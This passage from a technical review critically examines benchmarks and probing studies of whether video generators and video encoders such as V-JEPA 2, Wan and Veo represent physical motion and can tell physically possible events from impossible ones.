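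The researchers describe visual realism and physics scores as unrelated, but eight models are too few to establish that. The correlation would have needed to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link. Sora's score also partly reflects its cuts to other shots, which it often made despite instructions to keep the camera still. The metrics lower the score for a cut as if objects had moved to the wrong place. The study does show that a model's videos can look convincing and still score very badly.

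Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified*. They judged the prompts unclear for 69 of the 198 test videos and found irrelevant movement in the reference footage of 59. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but only the brush rotated. They corrected these errors and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. This reordered six newer models, including Sora 2 and Wan 2.2. The agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, so roughly 4 of the 15 pairs of models swapped order. Small differences between Physics-IQ scores are therefore weak evidence about which model handles physics better. The benchmark's problems are less likely to explain the wide gap between the 2025 models and real footage.

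### Trajectories in newer generators

Physics-IQ measures where pixels change, but not which object moved or how far. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) tracks each object in three dimensions. Its simulated scenes show everyday objects, such as apples and cans, falling, bouncing, rolling down ramps and colliding in realistic rooms. Eight generators received the first frame and a short description of each of 100 scenes, and had to generate the next two seconds. Software then estimated every object's position in the generated video. The trajectory error is the root-mean-square distance between the generated and correct positions, divided by how far the moving objects should travel on average from start to finish.

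| Generator | Trajectory error (lower is better) | Frame similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 1.98 | 0.722 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.02 | 0.735 |
| Grok Imagine | 2.30 | 0.901 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.47 | 0.879 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.63 | 0.902 |
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 2.64 | 0.925 |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.76 | 0.912 |
| Cosmos Predict 2.5 | 2.84 | 0.909 |

An error of 2 means that objects are typically off by twice the distance they should have travelled. Every model did worst on free fall, even though it involves only one object. All of them did worse on this measure than a still image would, because an object that hung in the air would never be further from its correct position than the length of its fall, giving an error of about 1 at most. Some of the excess probably comes from the measurement, since the software has to estimate depth from the generated frames and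 a few very inaccurate clips can inflate an average.

Jain and Wu attribute the large errors in free fall to early mistakes that affect many later positions during a long fall. But an object dropped from 50 to 70 cm lands in about a third of a second, so it should be down for most of the clip. Much of the error must therefore come from objects that hover, arrive late or come to rest in the wrong place.

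Frame similarity (a standard measure called SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the generated frames with those of the simulated ones. Models with higher similarity tended to have larger trajectory errors (correlation 0.89). This result depends heavily on the two versions of Seedance, which had the lowest error and by far the lowest similarity. Across the other six models, the correlation falls to about 0.49, too weak to mean much with so few models. Still, a frame can match well even when the object's path is wrong, because the object covers only a small part of the frame.

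When Jain and Wu trained Wan 2.2 further on 5,000 simulated clips, its trajectory error fell by about a fifth, while frame similarity barely changed. In their tests, the first frame doesn't show how heavy or bouncy an object is, so a generated bounce can be physically possible and still differ from the simulated one. This limitation matters more for bounces and collisions than for falls.

A benchmark called Morpheus reduces this problem. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) describes its metrics as based on physical laws. Jain and Wu explain that Morpheus checks generated motion against fitted equations of motion and conservation laws instead of one exact recording. For a thrown ball, such a test could check whether the ball slows as it rises by the amount that conservation of energy requires. Many different throws would pass, but a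 ball that sped up while rising would fail. This comes closer to testing whether the model follows a law, although a model could still pass by imitating throws it has seen.

### Dice, forks and pendulums

LeCun argued, in criticizing Sora, that a generator needs to produce only one plausible video to succeed. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) instead generated 32 videos from the same first frame and prompt, changing only the random seed. It used events with known odds, such as a die landing in a box or a ball rolling down a ramp that splits in two. A vision-language model identified the outcome in each video.

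Google's Veo 3.1 rolled the same number in all 32 dice videos. HappyHorse 1.0, a model from Alibaba, sent the ball left and right equally often at the fork, but drew the same lottery ball in every usable video. Sadeghi and colleagues had enough usable videos to test 44 combinations of scene and model, and the results for 28 differed significantly from the true odds. With 32 videos per combination, the test detects only large deviations, so the other 16 may also be wrong.

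Repeated outcomes are limited evidence against an internal physics engine, because an engine that started every roll from exactly the same position and velocity would also produce the same number each time. Conversely, a model could match the odds by learning how often each face appears, without simulating a tumbling die. Outcomes also depend on the model's settings. Sadeghi and colleagues reduced the guidance in the one model that allowed it, which weakened the prompt's influence on each step. The outcomes became more varied, but fewer videos were usable.

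The double pendulum, two rods joined by a hinge, is more informative about objects. The test required the rods to stay rigid and connected for the whole clip, and none of the six models managed this in more than 3 of 32 videos. This failure concerns whether a rigid object keeps its shape while it moves, not the odds of different outcomes. An engine with a stored description of each rod would keep its shape fixed.

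### The case for broad competence

Google DeepMind researchers who had worked on Physics-IQ also contributed to a much more optimistic study, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The team tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. The model could outline objects, detect edges, edit images, simulate tool use and solve mazes, among other things. The researchers see this as a sign that video models are becoming general-purpose vision models, much as language models became general-purpose tools for text.

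Outlining objects is the most relevant of these abilities here. To colour in a cup and leave the table alone, a model needs information about which pixels belong to the cup, so success is evidence that it has learned more than which patches of colour tend to border one another. Because the cup need not move, success isn't evidence that the model stores a velocity or a rule of motion. "No explicit training" means that the developers didn't train the model for the task, but the training videos may still have contained similar examples, such as someone tracing a path through a maze.

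These results are compatible with the poor trajectories in RigidBench, because Wiedemer and colleagues test which tasks a model can do at all, while Jain and Wu measure how closely it follows one particular path. A generator with useful but imprecise information about objects could do well on the first test and badly on the second. The hypothesis of distributed, task-specific information predicts such uneven results. They would be hard to explain if a single engine handled every task, unless the errors arose in processing after the engine.

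### What the output can reveal about the inside

Output tests are most informative about a model's internal computation when researchers change only one thing in the input. If a ball speeds up because it is blue, the computation that continues its motion must depend on colour. This rules out an engine in which only position and velocity determine the path, at least in that model. The activations may still encode the ball's true speed, and models of this kind must encode it in some form to reproduce speeds as accurately as they did within the training range. Kang and colleagues treated the models' internal knowledge as inaccessible and inferred it from predictions alone, but other researchers have since trained probes on their videos of parabolic motion.

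*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model represents the forces on it or because the prompt specified the fall. The RigidBench prompt for free fall explicitly describes the object as dropping. Tests could separate the two explanations by leaving the motion out of the prompt or by describing a motion that contradicts the opening frames. Rädsch and colleagues take a step in this direction with prompts meant to describe the setup and what starts the event, but not how it unfolds.

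Jain and Wu also examined Wan 2.2, one of the generators they had tested. They added noise to simulated clips, ran them through the model and averaged the activations of the tokens covering each object. Linear probes could read the object's position, and whether it was touching something, from the first block onwards, but could read its velocity only weakly. Removing the directions that carried position raised the model's denoising error far more than removing the same number of random directions. So the model uses information about where objects are, even though the objects in its own videos stray far from their correct paths. But the simulated clips already contained the correct positions, so this experiment can't show whether the model tracks them when it has to generate the motion itself.

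## What the layers of video encoders carry about physics

Jain and Wu probed Wan 2.2 for quantities that can be read directly from a simulator, such as position and contact. Researchers studying video encoders have also tested whether activations separate possible events from impossible ones. They measured this separation block by block and compared it with how well speed and direction could be read out.

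### Matched clips and violated expectations

The benchmark IntPhys tests video models with a method that developmental psychologists use on infants, who can't say what they expect. The psychologists show infants two nearly identical scenes, one of which contains something impossible, and record how long they look at each. If they look longer at the impossible scene, it has probably violated an expectation. IntPhys uses pairs of simulated clips. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen in both clips but come out again in only one, with everything else the same. The pairs test object permanence (things don't appear from nowhere or vanish), shape constancy (a cube doesn't become a cone) and continuity (things don't jump from place to place).

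Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used these clips to test V-JEPA. The model consists of an encoder, which turns frames into features, and a predictor, which estimates the features of frames that the encoder has not yet processed. The size of the predictor's error serves as a measure of surprise:

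surprise = ‖predicted features − observed features‖₁.

The bars with the small 1 mean adding up the absolute differences. Suppose the predictor predicts the features (0.2, 0.9). If the next frames have the features (0.3, 0.7), surprise is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the ball fails to reappear and the features are (0.8, 0.1), surprise is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The researchers averaged surprise over many moments of each clip and classified the clip with the higher average in each pair as the impossible one.

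V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs, although it had never trained on the benchmark. Its accuracy was 66% on GRASP, another set of simulated clips, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. A version trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues see these results as evidence that a system can learn to expect physically plausible events without built-in knowledge of objects.

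The task is much easier when the clips in a pair are compared than when each clip is judged alone. In the 60 public pairs for object permanence, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. The difference within a pair was only about 0.008, while the standard deviation across scenes was 0.012 to 0.016. A cluttered but possible scene can therefore produce more surprise than a simple impossible one. For clips judged alone, the researchers used each clip's peak surprise instead of its average, which worked better. The error rates below are for the largest V-JEPA on the benchmark's private test set.

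| Property | V-JEPA, pairs | People, pairs | V-JEPA, single clips | People, single clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 14.5% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 38.0% |

When the impossible event happened behind a screen, V-JEPA's error rate on single clips rose to 28% for object permanence and 44% for continuity, compared with 50% for guessing. Its success on single clips therefore depends largely on the impossible event being visible.

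V-JEPA also did worse when objects interacted. On GRASP, a smaller version did not significantly outperform untrained networks on solidity (objects don't pass through each other) or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest this may be because the frame rate was low and such interactions were rare in the training videos. Whatever the cause, a physics engine with general rules should handle collisions as well as disappearances.

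The same test gave a very different result for VideoMAE-v2, which predicts missing pixels. Its prediction errors detected impossible clips only slightly better than those of untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues, who include LeCun, attribute the difference to predicting in a learned feature space. But the two models also differ in their training data, and prediction errors reveal only the information a model uses to make its predictions. Joseph and colleagues later found that a probe could separate possible from impossible clips using the activations of the largest VideoMAE-v2. The probe had the advantage of labelled examples, but it couldn't have succeeded on new clips unless the activations contained relevant information.

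### A jump at a third of the depth

Joseph and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each block of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 to classify IntPhys clips as possible or impossible, after averaging each clip's tokens into one vector. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 tested, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early blocks, then rose sharply to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. They call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle blocks and fell towards the output. It rose similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller ones.

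A probe that detected shuffled frames showed the same jump at that depth, but probes that counted objects, classified still images or recognised everyday actions did not. The name "Physics Emergence Zone" therefore overstates the finding a little, because detecting shuffled frames doesn't require any law of mechanics. An IntPhys clip becomes impossible at a single frame, for example when a cube turns into a cone. If that happens in view, a network could detect it as an abrupt change between neighbouring frames. The evidence fits a zone where information about order and continuity over time becomes easy to read. A model of physics would need that information, but the information alone isn't a model of physics.

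To study motion, the researchers simulated 392 clips, each two-thirds of a second long, of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at 1 to 7 metres per second. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest blocks, but its direction became reliably readable only around the jump. One possible reason is that a faster ball crosses more of the floor and so changes more tokens. Averaging those changes could reveal the ball's speed without any information about its direction.

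The early blocks of the 24-block V-JEPA 2 contain only fragments of information about the direction of motion, each tied to a particular place in the picture. Between blocks 7 and 8, counting from 0, direction suddenly becomes readable from individual tokens. Around the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the picture starts to work on the other half. The network has turned local evidence of motion into a form that doesn't depend on position. Joseph and colleagues compare this to the primate visual system, where early areas respond to motion in small patches of the visual field and later ones combine these responses.

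### Five predictions of the physics-engine hypothesis

Joseph and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict all five assumptions they attribute to a physics engine, but the evidence is much weaker for some of these conclusions than for others.

They argue that an engine that works in stages should make velocity readable before acceleration. But both became readable at the same depth. In the test clips, however, the ball started at rest and accelerated at a constant rate for two-thirds of a second, so its average speed was always a third of its acceleration (for example, 2 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared). A probe could get the acceleration by reading the average speed and tripling it, so the result can't show whether the network represents acceleration separately. Varying the starting speeds would have removed this fixed ratio.

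They also expected a physics engine to store horizontal and vertical velocity, but found that speed and direction described the results better. The choice between these two descriptions is only a convention, and the direction probe itself predicts the sine and cosine of the angle, which are the vertical and horizontal components of velocity for a ball with a speed of 1. The finding is evidence about the order in which information becomes accessible, but hardly evidence against a compact state.

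### Whether perpendicular probes rule out a shared variable

Reuse is more central to the hypothesis. Joseph and colleagues reasoned that if the network had a single record of motion, the probes for direction of motion and for impossible events should share some dimensions. They tested this by collecting many probe directions for each property and measuring the angles between the resulting subspaces. Over most of the network, the subspace for impossible events was on average 69 to 75 degrees from the one for direction of motion and 80 to 83 degrees from the one for speed, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. They conclude that the two tasks do not reuse a common variable.

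The angles are what chance would produce. Activations in this version of V-JEPA 2 have 1,024 dimensions, and in a space that large, unrelated vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. At block 8, the direction subspace had 136 dimensions, so it should capture 136/1,024, or 13.3%, of an unrelated vector's squared length. That corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees, and the researchers measured 69.1. The speed subspace had 28 dimensions, which gives about 80.5 degrees by chance, and they measured 80.7. The angle for direction is therefore smaller because its subspace is larger, not because direction is more closely linked to impossible events.

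The absence of overlap counts against one simple form of reuse, in which the same dimensions indicate both where a ball is going and whether the event is possible. But a physics engine wouldn't work that way. Suppose a program stores a ball's position as 3 and its velocity as 2, and so predicts that the ball will be at 5 one step later. In a possible clip the ball is at 5 and the program records an error of 0, while in an impossible clip the ball is at 9 and the error is 4. If balls in both kinds of clip move left and right equally often, you can't tell the two kinds apart from velocity alone. A probe for impossible events would then put all its weight on the error, and a velocity probe would put all its weight on the velocity. The two probes would be perpendicular even though the program used the velocity to calculate the error.

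A better test would remove direction from the activations around block 8, run the remaining blocks, and check whether later probes can still detect impossible events. If they could, direction would be unnecessary for detecting them.

Joseph and colleagues ran a related intervention. They found that some attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention operation) focus on nearby tokens, and that these heads first appear around the jump. In those blocks, they stopped tokens from attending to others within a given distance in space or time, and spread the lost attention over the remaining tokens. They measured distance in space in patches on a 14 by 14 grid, and distance in time in steps of two frames, with eight steps per clip.

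| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Impossible events (accuracy) | Still images (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step, combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Performance fell far more on both motion tasks than on still-image classification, so the motion tasks clearly depend on attention in these blocks. It is less clear whether that attention is local, because blocking the current time step and the three on either side removes four to seven of the eight steps, depending on the token's position in the clip. The remaining attention is mostly to distant frames.

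The researchers take the shared damage as evidence of a shared mechanism, but the details suggest that the two tasks are also partly independent. Blocking three time steps reduced the detection of impossible events almost to chance but left direction fairly readable. The combined blocking made direction almost unreadable but left some ability to detect impossible events. If that ability depended entirely on the direction variable, it should have vanished too. This is better evidence against reuse than the angles are, but it is still not strong, because some impossible events can be detected without knowing direction. A cube turning into a cone, for example, is impossible whichever way it moves.

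### How many dimensions direction takes up

To test whether the network stores motion compactly, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, removed the dimensions it used from the activations, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until the probes failed. The direction probes failed only after about 40 to 50 features had been removed around the jump, and up to 80 near the output. Probes that distinguished possible from impossible clips failed after about 20. In an engine that stores each quantity in one or two dedicated dimensions, the probes would have failed almost immediately.

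This method can overestimate the number of dimensions, though. Suppose the activations store a quantity along a single line, but the fitted probe is 10 degrees off. Removing the probe's direction leaves a trace of the quantity with about 17% of its original strength (the sine of 10 degrees). If there is little noise, the next probe can multiply that trace by about six and read the quantity again. There may well be little noise here, because the simulated clips show one ball under constant conditions. The count also depends on when the researchers stop fitting new probes. In their comparison of subspaces, the ball's direction had between 14 and 136 dimensions in the first 20 blocks and 400 in each of the last four.

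Even so, direction is probably encoded across more than a couple of dimensions. Individual units respond most strongly to particular directions, and together these directions cover the full circle, an arrangement neuroscientists call a population code. When the researchers altered only the two dimensions of this circle, a probe's reading of direction hardly changed.

But a compact variable can be stored across many dimensions. Direction is a single angle, and a probe with two outputs decoded it from new clips at block 8 with near-perfect accuracy. A network could keep many copies of that angle, or spread it over many units to protect it from noise, and still use it as one general variable. Finding that storage is spread out rules out an engine that stores each quantity in a few dedicated dimensions, but it doesn't show that different tasks use different versions of the same quantity.

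The fifth prediction was that each object's state would sit in particular tokens. But after the jump, tokens all over the picture carried the ball's direction. With only one ball in the clip, the network can spread this information without confusing objects. Two balls moving in different directions would be a much harder test, because the network would have to represent which direction belongs to which ball. Joseph and colleagues also probed scenes with several objects, from the CLEVRER dataset, and found a rise at the same depth. However, the readout was weak, with an R² of at most about 0.35 for any type of object, and the test was not designed to show where in the picture the network stores each direction.

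Together, the five tests favour a distributed representation over a list of separate variables. They give much less support to the February 2026 preprint's conclusion that the representation is task-specific. In the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference held later that year, Joseph and colleagues instead describe the representations as distributed, hierarchical and "brain-like", which their evidence supports better.

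### Steering that only a probe can register

Joseph and colleagues also tried to edit the direction of motion encoded in the activations, so that balls rolling in eight different directions would all register as rolling at 90 degrees. They trained a series of probes on one set of clips and used them to edit the block 8 activations of other clips. They then measured the encoded direction with a probe they hadn't used for the editing. Before the edit, its readings differed from the target by 82.9 degrees on average. The error stayed above 50 degrees when they edited with one to five probes, and fell to 11.9 degrees with 20.

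An encoder outputs no video, so rewriting its activations couldn't change a ball's course on screen. The researchers also passed the rewritten activations straight to the second probe, without running them through the rest of the encoder. The experiment therefore shows that probes fitted on different clips find direction in the same part of the activations, which makes it unlikely that the first set relied on accidents of its training clips. It doesn't show that the network uses direction for anything. Researchers could test that by feeding altered features to V-JEPA 2's predictor and checking whether its predictions place the ball somewhere else.

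Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, makes the bolder claim that physical reasoning in an encoder can be steered directly. Alam trained probes to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips using the activations of VideoMAE-base, a 12-block predecessor of the models that Joseph and colleagues studied. The weights of the probe at block 5 define a direction in the activations, called a concept activation vector. Alam scaled this vector to length 1, multiplied it by a number α, and added the result to every token. The probe then rated every clip as almost certainly impossible when α was 5, and as almost certainly possible when α was −5.

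This outcome follows from the arithmetic of the probe's score, w · h + b, where h is the average activation vector and b is a constant. Moving h by α along the direction of w raises the score by α times the length of w, whatever w represents, so a probe trained on random labels would respond the same way.

Alam also reports that the effect occurs only when the vector is injected at block 5 or earlier, and takes this as evidence that the relevant representation is there. But the probe that measures the effect reads block 5, and a change at block 6 or later can't alter activations that the network has already computed, so the effect had to be zero for those later blocks. A probe at the last block would have tested whether later injections also have an effect.

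Probe accuracy wasn't notably higher at block 5 either. It was 70.1% there and 69.8% at block 0, a difference far smaller than the variation between test splits. This model shows no jump like the one in V-JEPA 2, which is consistent with the unreliable results Joseph and colleagues got for smaller VideoMAE-v2 models. Alam's experiment is therefore evidence that there is a modest signal about impossible events throughout the early blocks, but not that the signal affects what the encoder computes.

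### Camera motion, anomalies and harder clips

The results on IntPhys may not extend to more varied scenes. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), including Joseph, probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 for camera movement, unusual events (anomalies) in simulated scenes, and impossible events in IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with more complex environments. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%.

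| Property | AUC on test or validation clips | Depth of the best readout |
|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | 90–94% | Usually 60–70% |
| Anomalies | 62–68% | 63–85% |
| Impossible events (IntPhys 2) | Near 50% | None stands out |

Musa and colleagues interpret these depths as levels of abstraction, with camera motion at a lower level than anomalies. That is plausible, because probes could already read much of the camera motion a fifth of the way through the network, while anomalies became clearer much later. But in VideoMAE-v2, camera motion and anomalies are easiest to read at about the same depth. Camera motion also first becomes readable at an earlier depth than the direction of a ball but is easiest to read at a later one, so the order of these two properties depends on which measure is used.

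The failure on IntPhys 2 is more important, because it suggests that the high accuracy on the first IntPhys depended on simple scenes. Part of the failure may come from how the researchers divided the clips. They balanced possible and impossible clips between training and test sets but don't mention keeping clips from the same scene together. If a possible clip is in the training set and a nearly identical impossible clip is in the test set, a probe will tend to wrongly label the second clip possible too. Several AUC values of 43–45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, fit this explanation.

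Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?*, kept each scene's four clips together and found a moderate signal. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen by chance 17% of the time. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2 got 41% of the scenes right, and a more powerful probe that could compare tokens across time got 59%. Both results are well above chance, but the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 51 test scenes and the results were reported for the best of several depths. In the original V-JEPA, a small neural network probe scored 16% at a quarter of the depth and 45% at half, which is compatible with a jump around a third of the depth.

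A high score for detecting impossible events is not enough to show that an encoder tracks how objects move. Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames before running the encoder, without retraining the probes. On IntPhys 2, two of the V-JEPA probes scored exactly as well as before, so they must have relied on cues that don't depend on the order of events, such as which objects appear somewhere in the clip. Order did matter on the Minimal Video Pairs benchmark, where shuffling reduced the scores of the small-network probes by 39 to 61%.

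Musa and colleagues also found that as the camera moves, the features of successive moments in the middle blocks of V-JEPA 2 usually form a smooth curve. When they moved between two moments along this curve, the closest real frames followed each other smoothly, while moving in a straight line produced jumps. The "steered videos" in their paper consist of these retrieved frames, not new footage. Because they fitted the curve through the clip's own features, it was bound to stay closer to them than a straight line. The experiment shows that the path is curved, but not that the encoder uses the curve to represent the camera's position.

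Joseph and colleagues limit their conclusions to encoders trained by hiding parts of a video. They did not test how models represent contact, forces or long sequences of interactions, and they caution that a single simulated ball may not be representative of natural video. Given their caveat about diffusion models, the jump at a third of the depth and the spread of direction over dozens of dimensions may not hold in a video generator.

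## Whether generators internally separate possible from impossible events

A generator has internal states only for footage it makes, and nobody can make it produce the exact IntPhys clip in which the ball doesn't come out from behind the screen. To test generators on the same clips as encoders, researchers therefore have to construct the generators' internal states for those clips.

### Two ways to construct the missing states

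One way to get a generator's activations for a clip is to mix random noise into the clip's latent, as in training, and record the activations from a single pass. But each new draw of noise gives different activations for the same clip.

Esmati and colleagues run the sampler backwards instead. To undo a sampling step exactly, from the later latent Z_new to the earlier Z_old, they would have to solve

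Z_old = Z_new − Δt · v(Z_old, t_old),

where the unknown Z_old is also the network's input. Finding it would take several passes per step. The researchers therefore use the rate at the latent they already have:

Z_old ≈ Z_new − Δt · v(Z_new, t_new).

This is the reverse Euler step, and it needs only one pass. Repeating it 100 times leads from the clean latent back to noise.

Suppose the latent is a single number, Z, and the network's rate is v = 2 − Z. A forward step of 0.1 takes Z from 1 to 1.1. The approximate backward step uses the rate at 1.1, which is 0.9, so it returns Z to 1.1 − 0.09 = 1.01 instead of 1. With two steps of 0.05 in each direction, the error falls from 0.01 to about 0.005.

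Esmati and colleagues prove that the total error also shrinks in proportion to the step size. But their bound grows exponentially with the network's sensitivity to small changes in the latent. They don't estimate that sensitivity, so the proof doesn't show whether 100 steps are enough. As a practical check, they ran the sampler forwards from the recovered noise and got the original video back with minor flaws.

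### What linear probes read from three generators

Esmati and colleagues used this method to probe Wan-1.3B (the small version of Wan 2.1), CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. They used clips from IntPhys and from InfLevel, whose impossible events include violations of gravity, solidity and continuity. They averaged all the tokens in a block into one vector, trained a linear probe on 60% of the clips and tested it on the rest. The probe classified each clip on its own.

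Probes on Wan-1.3B at the halfway point between noise and clean video classified 81.27% of clips correctly, averaged over both benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, the encoder's 24-block version. All three generators averaged higher than both tested sizes of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. A linear probe on the clean latent scored 50%, the same as guessing.

The lead over V-JEPA 2 is less impressive than it looks, because these figures are also averages over all the blocks of each network. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 scored near 50% in the first third of its blocks and about 85–95% soon afterwards. A network that scored 50% in 8 of its 24 blocks and 85% in the other 16 would average about 73%. A generator with a weaker signal spread more evenly over its blocks could beat that average even if its best block were no better than V-JEPA 2's.

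In the generators, readout was most accurate at block 22 of 30 in Wan, block 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and block 17 of 28 in LTX. It was usually worst at the first two blocks. Noise level mattered much less than the choice of block. The best block scored above 76% at every noise level except zero. Esmati and colleagues see a parallel between the best blocks and the Physics Emergence Zone in encoders, but that zone is where accuracy starts to rise, a third of the way in, not where it peaks. When the researchers corrupted blocks during generation, the largest effects came mostly from early blocks, not from those with the most accurate readout.

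They conclude from the 50% score that the transformer itself constructs the signal. But the score shows only that their linear readout failed on the clean latent, and later work was able to read plausibility from the latent. At the halfway point, the network also receives a latent that 50 backward steps have already reworked, each with a full pass through the network, rather than the clean latent. Some of the signal may have entered during those steps. Probing these recovered latents would show how much the final pass adds.

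On IntPhys 2, which has photorealistic scenes and moving cameras, the generators' lead disappeared. Every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%. The encoders did best on immutability (objects keep their properties), LTX did best on continuity, and the generators were slightly ahead on solidity.

The researchers also ran Kang and colleagues' clips of a ball flying in a parabola through the models and trained probes on the activations to predict the ball's initial position and velocity. R² was at least 0.99 for both quantities in all three generators, except for velocity in Wan, where it was 0.88. The activations therefore carry precise information about the flight. But the models had the whole flight as input, so the probe may have computed the initial velocity from the ball's later positions.

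Wan was the best of the three generators on plausibility and the worst on velocity, so its plausibility readout probably doesn't depend on a precise record of speed. Esmati and colleagues suggest that Wan's narrower vectors (1,536 numbers, against 1,920 and 2,048 in the other two) force it to keep the broad course of events and drop finer detail. They call this suggestive because the models differ in many other ways. Wider vectors also make it easier for a probe to fit chance features of its training clips, and IntPhys has only 360 public clips.

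### Whether the models know more than they show

Esmati and colleagues claim in their subtitle that video diffusion models sometimes "know more than they show". They argue that a probe can separate possible from impossible events in the activations, while models of this kind still generate videos that break the same physical laws. They infer that the models must contain knowledge that does not reach the output.

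This argument combines evidence from two different tasks, processing an existing clip and generating a new one. When the network processes an IntPhys clip, it has every frame, including those in which the ball should have reappeared, and attention can compare the frames before the ball goes behind the screen with those after. When it generates a video, it has to work out where the ball goes. A network could therefore recognize an impossible event without being able to generate the correct one. To establish the claim, researchers would have to let a generator continue the opening of such a clip, wait for a mistake, and check whether the activations behind that mistake mark it as impossible.

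*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested generators without training a probe. The researchers rendered matched possible and impossible clips, added the same noise to both and had the model predict the noise. A model that has learned which events are likely should make a smaller error on the possible clip. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the error is larger on the possible clip, so guessing gives 50% and lower is better.

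Over twelve scenarios, from colliding balls to moving shadows, Wan-1.3B scored 48.0%, CogVideoX-2B 48.2% and a version of LTX 44.7%, where lower is better. Hunyuan, the best of the twelve generators, scored 43.6%. So a trained probe can separate possible from impossible clips in the Wan, CogVideoX and LTX families, but the models' own predictions hardly favour the possible ones. The two studies used different clips, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result resembles the one for VideoMAE-v2, whose prediction errors barely detected impossible events even though a probe on its activations could detect them.

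The averages hide large differences between scenarios. Wan-1.3B had smaller errors on the impossible video in 20% of pendulum comparisons and 78% of river comparisons. Chance would give about 50%, so the model did distinguish possible from impossible rivers, but in the wrong direction. Yuan and colleagues kept textures, lighting and camera the same within each comparison, but breaking a physical law changes the motion itself, and some impossible motions may be easier to denoise. They report that their ranking of models agrees well with human preferences, so the score captures something about physical quality, but for any single scenario it also reflects how hard the motion is to denoise.

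### Discarding bad videos before they are finished

If activations mark a physical mistake early, a developer could stop generating a bad video before it is finished. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) tried this with CogVideoX-2B in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*. Their clips came from VideoPhy, a collection of about 4,500 generated videos that people had labelled as physically plausible or not. They added random noise to each latent at three levels, ran the network once and averaged the tokens within each latent frame. Averaging within frames kept the order of events, which averaging over the whole clip would have blurred.

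Linear probes reached an AUC of 0.55 to 0.64 on videos that CogVideoX-2B had generated itself, depending on block and noise level. The same probe on the noisy latent reached about 0.54. The highest value came from block 10, whereas Esmati and colleagues got their best readout of the same model from block 21. Tang and colleagues mention 343 training videos in their main text, and with so few, chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.03. The exact peak is therefore uncertain, and the two results don't seriously conflict.

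The signal also transferred poorly. Probes trained and tested on videos from the same generator had an average AUC of 0.64, but this fell to 0.54 when they were tested on videos from a different generator. Probes that detected plausibility in general should have worked across generators. These may have learned the particular flaws that accompany one generator's mistakes, such as flicker. To check whether visual quality explained the signal, Tang and colleagues removed whatever correlated with an automatic score of how well a video matches its prompt. The AUC hardly changed, but this doesn't rule out flaws like flicker, because a flickering video can still match its prompt.

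They then trained a small network, the verifier, to score unfinished videos. The procedure starts four runs from different noise. When the latent is still fairly noisy, it keeps the two runs with the highest scores. Somewhat later it drops one of those and finishes the other. With 50 sampling steps per run, this takes about 120 steps in total, compared with 200 for finishing all four runs.

The researchers used automatic judges to score videos for PhyGenBench's 160 prompts about physical phenomena. The chosen videos scored 0.515. Completing all four runs before picking the best with the same verifier gave the same score but took 778 seconds per prompt instead of 490. Dropping runs at random scored 0.490. In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4o picked the verifier's choice for 50 prompts and the random choice for 33, and most of the rest were ties. If each of these 83 picks were a coin flip, a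 split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

Two other results make it doubtful that the verifier caused even this small gain. GPT-4o preferred videos kept at random from four runs to ordinary single runs by 55.6% to 18.8%, a wider margin than for the videos the verifier chose (50.0% to 25.6%). Keeping one of four runs at random is no better, on average, than making a single run, so either the two set-ups differed in something other than selection or GPT-4o was an unreliable judge.

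The second result comes from the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, where the verifier gave all candidates nearly the same score and, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, operated near chance. The benchmark score still rose by 0.043, which they attribute to the diversity of the candidates. Diversity helps only if something picks the better candidates, so this rise probably reflects noise or a difference in set-up. It is also larger than the 0.025 rise that they attribute to the verifier in CogVideoX-2B.

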